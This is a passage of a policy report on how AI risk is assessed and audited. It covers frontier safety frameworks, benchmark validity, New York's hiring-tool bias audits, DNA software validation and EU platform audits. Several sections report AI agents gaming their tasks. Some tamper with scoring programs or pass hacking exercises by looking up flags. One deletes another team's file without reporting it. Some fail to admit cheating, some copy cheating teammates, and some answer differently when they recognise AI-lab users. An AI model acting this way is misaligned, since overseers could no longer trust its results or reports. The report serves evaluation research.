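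*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers the frameworks of thirteen organisations. At least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. Meta's critical threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a second model with the same abilities might never reach it. Microsoft and Amazon were vaguer, comparing their models with other available tools, which could include competitors' models.

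Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons. Anthropic argued that if another developer had already passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, the extra risk from relaxing its own would be "small". OpenAI made a similar argument and added conditions: it would admit the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and act only if overall risk did not meaningfully increase. Williams and colleagues grant that this is intuitively reasonable, since expensive safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can use an equally capable model that has none.

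Critics object that a company can hardly ever establish that a competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Companies struggle to determine how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Competitors also keep some safeguards secret, so an outsider can easily underestimate them.

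Even with perfect information, the argument wouldn't always hold. It works best for an attacker who needs only one capable model and already has it. Harm to users' mental health probably grows with the number of people who use poorly protected models, so a second careless company adds to the damage. An attacker might also combine two models with different strengths.

The baseline can also rise gradually. In the example above, ten more companies could each release a model one point riskier than the last, and the attacker's chance would rise from 10% to 20% without anyone exceeding the 3-point limit. Williams and colleagues describe how this could happen but do not show that it has. Nothing in the frameworks would reliably prevent it.

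Anthropic has since given the competitive argument a larger role. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company introduced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 mainly in response to a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all frontier developers do and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. The new version removed Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues, who criticise other companies for weakening commitments without explanation, credit Anthropic with publishing its reasons at length. Those reasons help readers judge the decision, but they don't set a fixed level of risk against which to check the next model.

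### Three developers on one risk

Companies with similar grades can approach the same problem differently, as they do with loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and cannot be stopped. Loss of control was the weakest area for safeguards in the study of frameworks, with a median score of 6%. The table shows what Stelling and colleagues found in the 2025 policies of the three companies that now lead the Future of Life Institute's index.

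| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a model is under control | Will develop "an affirmative case"; no plan for how | A list of desired properties, such as being unable to act autonomously | "Actively researching approaches" |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership; the board can reverse the decision | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
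| Outside checks | A review about once a year of whether staff followed procedure | Outside tests of safeguards if the company judges them necessary | Possible use of outside experts |
| What it promises to publish | Summaries of evaluations | Tests, results and reasoning for major releases | No promise to publish results |

The criteria differ as well. One of OpenAI's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. This is measurable, although people could disagree about what counts as a generation. Google DeepMind once used a comparable figure, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but replaced it in September 2025 with "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

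These policies partly specify three of the seven things a reader has to know about an assessment: the criteria, the assessors and what the company will publish. They cannot specify which version the company tested, what methods it used or what it found, so a reader has to look for those in the system card, which can include a number without the information needed to interpret it.

Kouremetis (2026) points out in *Every Model Cheats* that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported pass rates of nearly 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, without an audit for cheating. A model passes these exercises by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag, which it can do by breaking into the target system or by looking up the answer online.

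Kouremetis, writing for the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 such tasks and inspected every run. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so more than a third of the passes came from cheating. This doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on Cybench in Anthropic's tests, and an earlier US government audit found cheating in only 0.3% of Cybench logs. But two developers could report the same pass rate for models with very different hacking skills, and readers of the cards couldn't tell unless both developers had checked for cheating.

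A reporting standard would help with this. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed one called STREAM, after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It starts with tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers would explain what a test measures and why that matters for a real threat, how they ran and scored it, and how hard they tried to bring out the model's full abilities. They would also report what they compared the result with and how it affected their decisions. Readers could then use the scoring rules to check whether an answer copied from the internet counted as a pass.

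STREAM would standardise how developers report their tests, but each developer would still choose which tests to run. Two companies could fully meet the standard using different tests, and a buyer would understand each result but not know which model was safer.

### One test for everyone

The security startup Gray Swan instead runs the same tests on different developers' models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team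 was still using and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, against 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer choosing among these three models therefore faces very different chances that an agent will cut corners. Comparing policies could not have revealed such differences, especially within one company, since Google DeepMind has a single safety framework and a single grade in the index. A common test also gives developers much less freedom to choose a flattering measure. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so developers can't easily train their models on them, but outsiders also can't check whether the questions are good.

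Each result applies only to the hazard tested. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a tenth of Gemini 4 Neon's rate, but the gap was smaller on another Gray Swan test, which measured how often attackers can talk a model into helping with biological weapons. A single attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. In the same week, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another common measure, of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, but a model could score well on it and still cheat at its work.

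Cheating rates also depend on the test conditions. When Kouremetis added increasingly strict instructions not to cheat, the average rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. In its own cyber tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defined cheating as any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These figures are not comparable with Gray Swan's, because the tasks, models and definitions of cheating all differ. AISI also found that the models did not consistently admit to cheating, so asking them is no substitute for a test.

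Whether an agent cheats also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and when the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Tests of single agents could therefore greatly underestimate how much cheating a business would see when it deploys agents in teams.

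Like a hiring tool's impact ratio, a cheating rate is only one input to a risk assessment. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks would cheat on 8,000 out of a million. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the tasks are, who would notice and how much damage each cheat could do. Deleting a file in a test environment, for example, does no damage.

Someone still has to decide how good a result must be. The research organisation FAR.AI proposed a minimum in July 2026, after testing four models' safeguards under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be broken for under $300 each. FAR.AI built its minimum entirely from defences that other developers already use. That makes it hard for a company to call the minimum impractical,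 but it also ties the standard to what competitors do, and even the best of them may not be doing enough.

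## What happened where the law already required an assessment or audit?

Some governments required assessments or audits before developers had agreed on a method. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, US crime laboratories have to test DNA software before using it on cases, Canadian federal departments have to score the automated systems they plan to use, and the largest online platforms in the European Union have to pay for an audit every year. The most complete evidence comes from New York City.

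### New York's rule for hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates that they use such a tool. Enforcement began in July 2023, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the law was the first to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

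The audit consists mostly of calculating impact ratios. An independent auditor divides the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75.

Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, which may not be the employer's cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's.

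A ratio of 0.75 is below the usual warning level of 0.8, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.2 and still comply with Local Law 144, although it might well be sued under other laws against discrimination.

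Employers also have some choice over the data. Auditors normally use records of real applicants, and they may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. An invented case shows how much pooling can change the ratio:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
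|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Large employer | 360 of 900 (40%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 0.95 |

The small employer selects women half as often as men and can publish a ratio of 0.95. Pooling can also make fair employers look biased. Suppose one employer selects half of its 800 male applicants and half of its 200 female applicants, and another selects a tenth of its 200 male applicants and a tenth of its 800 female applicants. Each selects men and women at the same rate, but together they select 42% of the men and 18% of the women, a ratio of 0.43.

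If there are too few real records, the auditor can use test data, and the department has set no requirements for that data. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Looking for the audits

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for audits as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything. Among 391 employers, they counted 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). Eleven employers had published both.

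The 95% of employers for which the researchers found no audit report did not necessarily break the law. Of all the employers studied, 124 had no job open in New York at the time, though the researchers found only 14 reports among the 267 that did. More importantly, the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, meaning that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets this definition, and of the 26 that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

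Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, has no tool, or has a tool that falls outside the definition. The study was limited to employers that hire Cornell graduates, mostly for professional jobs. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send by email.

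Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8. Most hiring tools may be that even-handed, but employers with bad results also had reason not to publish them. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs far more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, if not most, fall below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began searching. Wright and colleagues say their data can't prove that employers hid bad results, but the data are what one would expect if they had.

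### Inside the published audits

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of audits and reports less favorable findings. The researchers gathered every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, for a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central list and some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

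Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the tiny share of low ratios in the earlier study, because a full audit can contain more than 20 ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool favoured white applicants over a non-white group by more than the four-fifths rule allows, and the rest followed no clear pattern. Job seekers, journalists and regulators would have had great difficulty learning any of this without the law.

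Many of the ratios are much less certain than they look, however. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and had to leave them out. The department does not allow auditors to guess. A worked example in the rules of the City of New York can be used to show how much this matters. In the example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), a ratio of 0.84. It also assesses 250 people of unknown sex or race, whom the calculation ignores. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere between these limits:

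- If the tool selected none of the 250: 170 ÷ 640 = 27%, a ratio of 0.51
- If it selected all of them: 420 ÷ 640 = 66%, a ratio of 1.27

These are extreme assumptions. When Gerchick and colleagues applied the same method to the real audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. A reader of a typical audit can't rule out a serious disparity, though neither figure estimates how many tools were biased.

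Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sound, because one selection can change a small group's ratio a lot. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But if such groups are left out every year, nobody learns how the tools treat them. In the Cornell study, employers omitted a fifth of the ratios under this rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

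Some audits could hardly have found bias. Test data appeared in 16% of the reports. One auditor used a random number function to make up the applicants' scores, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Auditors also applied the formula inconsistently. The law compares each group with the most-selected group, so a ratio should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, generally because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison.

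Companies still made claims about their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed. The law did not define what it meant to pass an audit, so the firm could decide for itself.

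### Enforcement, and the case for the law

Enforcement of Local Law 144 relies on complaints from the public, who usually can't tell whether an employer is covered. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

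The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it now has more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's advice to clients, expects more aggressive enforcement from the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the FTC. It is still unclear whether this enforcement will extend to hiring tools.

The Comptroller's review is also evidence in the law's favour. Two teams could review the same 32 audits and disagree about specific violations because the city had specified what a summary must include. Nobody could do the same with Developer A's one-page checklist. The law also made much more information public. Only four auditors in Costanza-Chock and colleagues' 2022 survey linked to any results, but three years later anyone could download Gerchick and colleagues' dataset of 116 audits. At least one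 employer told the Cornell researchers that it had chosen not to use its automated tools for New York jobs. Wright and colleagues think the law may do the most good by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them.

That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the law reduced discrimination. Nobody knows how many employers use such tools, and those with the worst results are probably the least likely to publish. Wright and colleagues suggest that the law cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the score, and that it set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. A minimum alone would give employers with bad results another reason to hide them, so it would work better if employers also had to file every audit in a public repository, as both research teams propose.

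### DNA software and the letter of a standard

Crime laboratories, unlike New York's auditors, had a detailed technical standard, ASB 018. Jin and colleagues found that five validation reports from four laboratories could all comply with it and still miss its aims. They listed every "shall" requirement in the standard, read each one as permissively as possible, and looked for any passage in the reports that could satisfy it. This method shows the least a laboratory could do and still plausibly claim to comply, though an actual inspector might be stricter.

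The software compares a sample from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA. If the sample is a mixture, the analyst first estimates how many people contributed to it. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the sample fits the theory that the suspect contributed than the theory that an unknown person did. A wrong estimate can make the ratio misleading. In one of the New York City laboratory's tests, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the ratio sometimes wrongly supported the theory that someone whose DNA was present had not contributed.

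Two other laboratories avoided this problem by giving the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst working on a real case would not know. ASB 018 permits this because it requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and, separately, to evaluate the analyst's inputs, but not to measure how accurate the software is when an analyst supplies those inputs. A laboratory can therefore meet both requirements without finding out how reliable its results will be in court.

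The standard also defines validation as checking that a system meets its "predetermined specifications" but does not require anyone to write specifications. In tests by Maryland's state police laboratory, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, yet the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". At a false positive rate of 1.3%, the software would wrongly point towards 13 of every 1,000 people who had not contributed to a sample. A defence lawyer and a prosecutor might disagree about whether that is acceptable, but the laboratory had set no limit beforehand that either could hold it to.

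ASB 018 does not seem to have changed much. Three of the five reports predate its publication in 2020, and a fourth, from 2021, does not mention it. All four could meet the standard anyway, so these laboratories would not have had to change how they worked. The researchers think the drafters may have made the standard too compatible with what laboratories already did. Only five of perhaps a hundred reports are public, so it is hard to know how typical these laboratories are.

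The reports can still protect defendants when they set clear limits. In *US v. Ortiz* and *US v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded results from this kind of software because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories had validated. ASB 018's definitions and factsheet show that its drafters wanted every laboratory to establish such a range, but the standard does not require it. An explicit requirement would have helped, and it could have let each laboratory set its own range.

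### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government wrote the assessment itself. Under its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that wants to automate decisions about the public must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using the system, and then publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns points for answers about matters such as the type of decision, the data and how easily the effects can be reversed. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four impact levels, from level I (up to 25%) to level IV (above 75%).

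A second group of questions covers safeguards, such as consultation and checks on data quality. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, its impact score drops by 15%. Suppose a system for deciding benefit claims scores 58%, which puts it in level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 49%, which puts it in level II. The directive requires a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV but not at level II, so the deduction could determine whether an official looks at a claim.

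The directive improves on New York's law in an important way because its results have consequences. Every department answers the same questions and is scored the same way, and outsiders can dispute a published answer. But the department that wants the system also fills in the form, so it has an incentive to be optimistic. An official who answers that a refused benefit is easy to reverse gets a lower score and fewer obligations. The directive requires peer review from level II upwards, which should catch some mistakes, but a system wrongly placed in level I escapes that review. Somebody outside the department would have to check the answers, at least for a random sample of systems, since changing the questions would not solve this problem.

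### Yearly audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor examines whether the platform has met its obligations under the Act and gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

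Some of these obligations are easy to check, such as the duty to have a contact point for users. Others depend on words that the auditor has to interpret. For example, platforms have to deal with reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner. Suppose two platforms both take 48 hours on average, but one's auditor takes "timely" to mean within 24 hours and the other's takes it to mean within 72. The first platform gets a negative conclusion and the second a positive one for the same performance. The duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society, such as harm to elections, is even harder to audit, since there may be no obvious number to measure.

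An EU regulation on these audits requires auditors to use a common report template and describe their criteria in it. Readers can therefore find out what "timely" meant in each audit, which they can't do with most assessment claims. But counting positive and negative conclusions would be a poor way to compare platforms unless their auditors had used the same criteria.

Auditors would probably welcome more guidance. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, draw partly on their experience at BABL AI, a firm that has performed audits under New York's law. They credit both that law and the Digital Services Act with setting rules on who may be an auditor, but complain that regulations generally give little guidance on how to conduct an audit. They argue that audit criteria must be observable conditions that let an auditor form "an unambiguous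 opinion" on whether the system meets each one. They would gain commercially from such an audit regime, but the New York audits with ratios above 1 support their point.

A platform also chooses and pays its auditor. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites the worry that large companies could use their market power to influence auditors, which scholars call audit capture. Under the paper's definition, a platform's official auditor would be second-party because it works under contract to the platform. An auditor who depends on a platform for next year's fee may be tempted to choose the 72-hour reading of "timely", and without shared criteria it would be hard to show that this choice was wrong.

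The Act partly remedies this by also giving approved researchers a right to request data from the platforms. The platforms don't pay these researchers, who can study a risk that the official auditor overlooked or test it against stricter criteria. Hartmann and colleagues want to extend this access to journalists and civil society groups. New York's experience suggests that wider access would be useful. The researchers who exposed the missing data and made-up scores there had no official role, and they could do so only because the law had made the audits public.

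## Why has no agreed method for assessing AI risk emerged?

New York could write a formula for its bias audits because they measure only selection rates. Nobody has a comparable formula for the risks of an AI system as a whole. One reason is technical, in that researchers don't yet know how to measure many of the risks well. There are also institutional obstacles, such as slow standards bodies and closed company records, and political ones, since people disagree about which risks matter and some benefit from vague terms. Research alone can't remove all these obstacles because reluctant developers could still keep their records closed, and legislation wouldn't make unreliable tests reliable.

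### No shared list of harms

Two risk assessments are hard to compare unless both cover the same harms. Sherman and Eisenberg (2023), of the AI governance company Credo AI, proposed a common list of nine risk categories in *AI Risk Profiles*: misuse, compliance, environmental and societal impact, explainability, fairness, long-term risk, performance, privacy and security. Their standard template had sections for the risks in each category, the developer's safeguards, test results, and the laws and standards the product met. They filled it in for five products, including Claude and GitHub Copilot, using public information.

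Such a list makes omissions easier to notice. Developer A's checklist, with its three risks to the company, would have had an obvious gap under fairness. But finding the specific risks in each category still depended on expert judgement, which left what Sherman and Eisenberg called "significant latitude for subjectivity". Their summary table marked each category only as relevant or not, which they admitted gives a remote danger the same weight as an immediate one. They considered scoring the risks instead, but thought that without data on actual harm the scores would reflect the assessor's biases.

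### Tests that may measure something else

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. The participants included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, set out the points of broad agreement. They found that existing ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and that tests are often weak in three respects:

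- Internal validity, or whether the result reflects a real ability. A model that passes a hacking exercise by looking up the answer online may be unable to hack.
- External validity, or whether the result holds outside the test.
- Construct validity, or whether the test captures the idea it is named after. A "deception" test might only measure how well a model plays a role it was given.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) suggests how large the second problem could be. It compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that AI can complete with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough, partly because Naam derived the estimates from a different index of capability, but even a tenfold gap would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to set a legal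 limit using a benchmark.

Models can also behave differently under test. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that models' answers vary with who the user appears to be (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who seemed to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't, which makes the problem harder to detect.

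Song and colleagues proposed a research agenda in response. They want measurement methods designed for AI, because methods borrowed from insurance work well for financial losses but can miss risks that arise from several interacting causes. For harms that haven't happened yet, they recommend techniques from nuclear safety and aviation, such as scenario analysis and structured surveys of expert judgement. They also want secure facilities where outsiders can test a model without seeing its parameters and the developer can't see which tests they run. They deliberately left out policy research, so the agenda doesn't cover who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

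### Why measurement is getting harder

METR's best-known measure shows how even a good test can become less useful as models improve. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

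METR needed harder tasks because the best models could already do most of the old ones. When a model passes almost everything, the test can't show how much more it could do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra works at METR. Longer tasks are expensive to add because people have to do them first, to establish how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) works out the human time needed for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people doing each one:

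50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

At specialists' rates, that could easily cost more than $1 million.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January 2026 update that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. If a regulator had set a limit of three hours, GPT-5 would have been under it on the old test and over it on the new one, although the model hadn't changed. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

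METR's trend is more reliable than its individual figures, so its data can support the claim that models are improving quickly much better than they can support a fixed limit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

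A limit based on relative improvement would have its own problem, because equal relative improvements can differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

AI performance is even harder to assess on work with no checkable answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. Yet AI would need this kind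 of judgement to take over AI research, one of the dangers that developers' safety frameworks are supposed to cover.

### Models with no fixed use

Product safety standards normally start from what a product is for. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes EU specifications for diagnostic tests for conditions such as HIV. The specifications state how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, what to record and what thresholds the test has to exceed.

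An applicant-ranking tool also has a definite use, so Developer B knew to compare shortlisting rates. A general-purpose model might both give medical advice and interview job applicants, and each use would need different tests. Its developer can look for generic problems, such as leaking personal data, but can't foresee every product that other companies will build on it. Those companies know the use but often lack control over the training data and the model's design. A standard could divide the work between them, with the developer reporting what the model can do and the company that deploys it assessing the particular use. Pouget and Zuhdi recommend a similar division.

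### How hard the tester tries

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of single attempts, and a safety framework requires stronger safeguards once the success rate reaches 20%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. For ten attempts:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success | Compared with the 20% threshold |
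|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Below |
| 2 | 19% | Below |
| 3 | 27% | Above |
| 10 | 65% | Above |

A developer who counts single attempts can release the model without extra safeguards, while one who allows three attempts can't. Both can truthfully say they tested the model against a 20% threshold.

In practice, repeated attempts are often not independent. A model that fails because it lacks a particular fact may fail the same way every time. An average success rate of 10% over many tasks could mean that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, in which case repetition would add nothing. Repetition did make a large difference for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra reports that, of 19 software tasks that METR estimates would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 (74%) at least some of the time but only 4 (21%) reliably.

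The relevant figure depends on the threat. A hacker may be able to try hundreds of times and see immediately when an attack works. Someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may get only a few tries and not know which step went wrong. A useful threshold would therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets, and choosing that number requires no scientific advance.

Testers also choose the software and instructions that surround the model. METR ran five models on the same tasks with two set-ups, and two of the models did significantly better with one than with the other. Users may later find a method that no tester tried. Researchers discovered only after one system's release that it gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. Song and colleagues, who mention this case, conclude that current tests can't rule out a harmful capability. Developers therefore have an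 incentive to test less thoroughly, because those that try less hard will tend to find less risk.

### Slow standards, closed records and few assessors

Pouget and Zuhdi write that standards usually take about three years to develop and often more than five to update. If METR's horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double ten times in three years, a roughly 1,000-fold increase. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a committee that specified today's tests in detail would probably publish them after they had stopped being useful.

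Slow standards committees only partly explain the lack of a common method. Gray Swan runs the same tests on rival companies' models without waiting for a standards body, but a startup can't require developers to act on the results.

Much of the best evidence is also inside the companies. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave METR internal benchmark scores, training data metrics and interviews with staff, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.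 That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent other researchers from checking the analysis or building a common method on it.

Access alone doesn't produce agreement either. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), part of the same project, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. Better access would not have fixed this problem, because two well-informed readers could still apply the threshold differently.

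People who can do this work are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But the law professor Lilian Edwards called working alongside a company's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture," since auditors may become reluctant to criticise them.

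### Disagreement and self-interest

Assessing AI risk requires decisions about which harms count and how much risk is acceptable, which better tests wouldn't settle. The EU's AI Act covers risks to fundamental rights, of which the EU's charter contains fifty. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to these rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and the authority. Consumer and digital-rights groups agreed that such decisions should stay within the democratic process. Existing risk management standards leave organisations to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, with little guidance on how.

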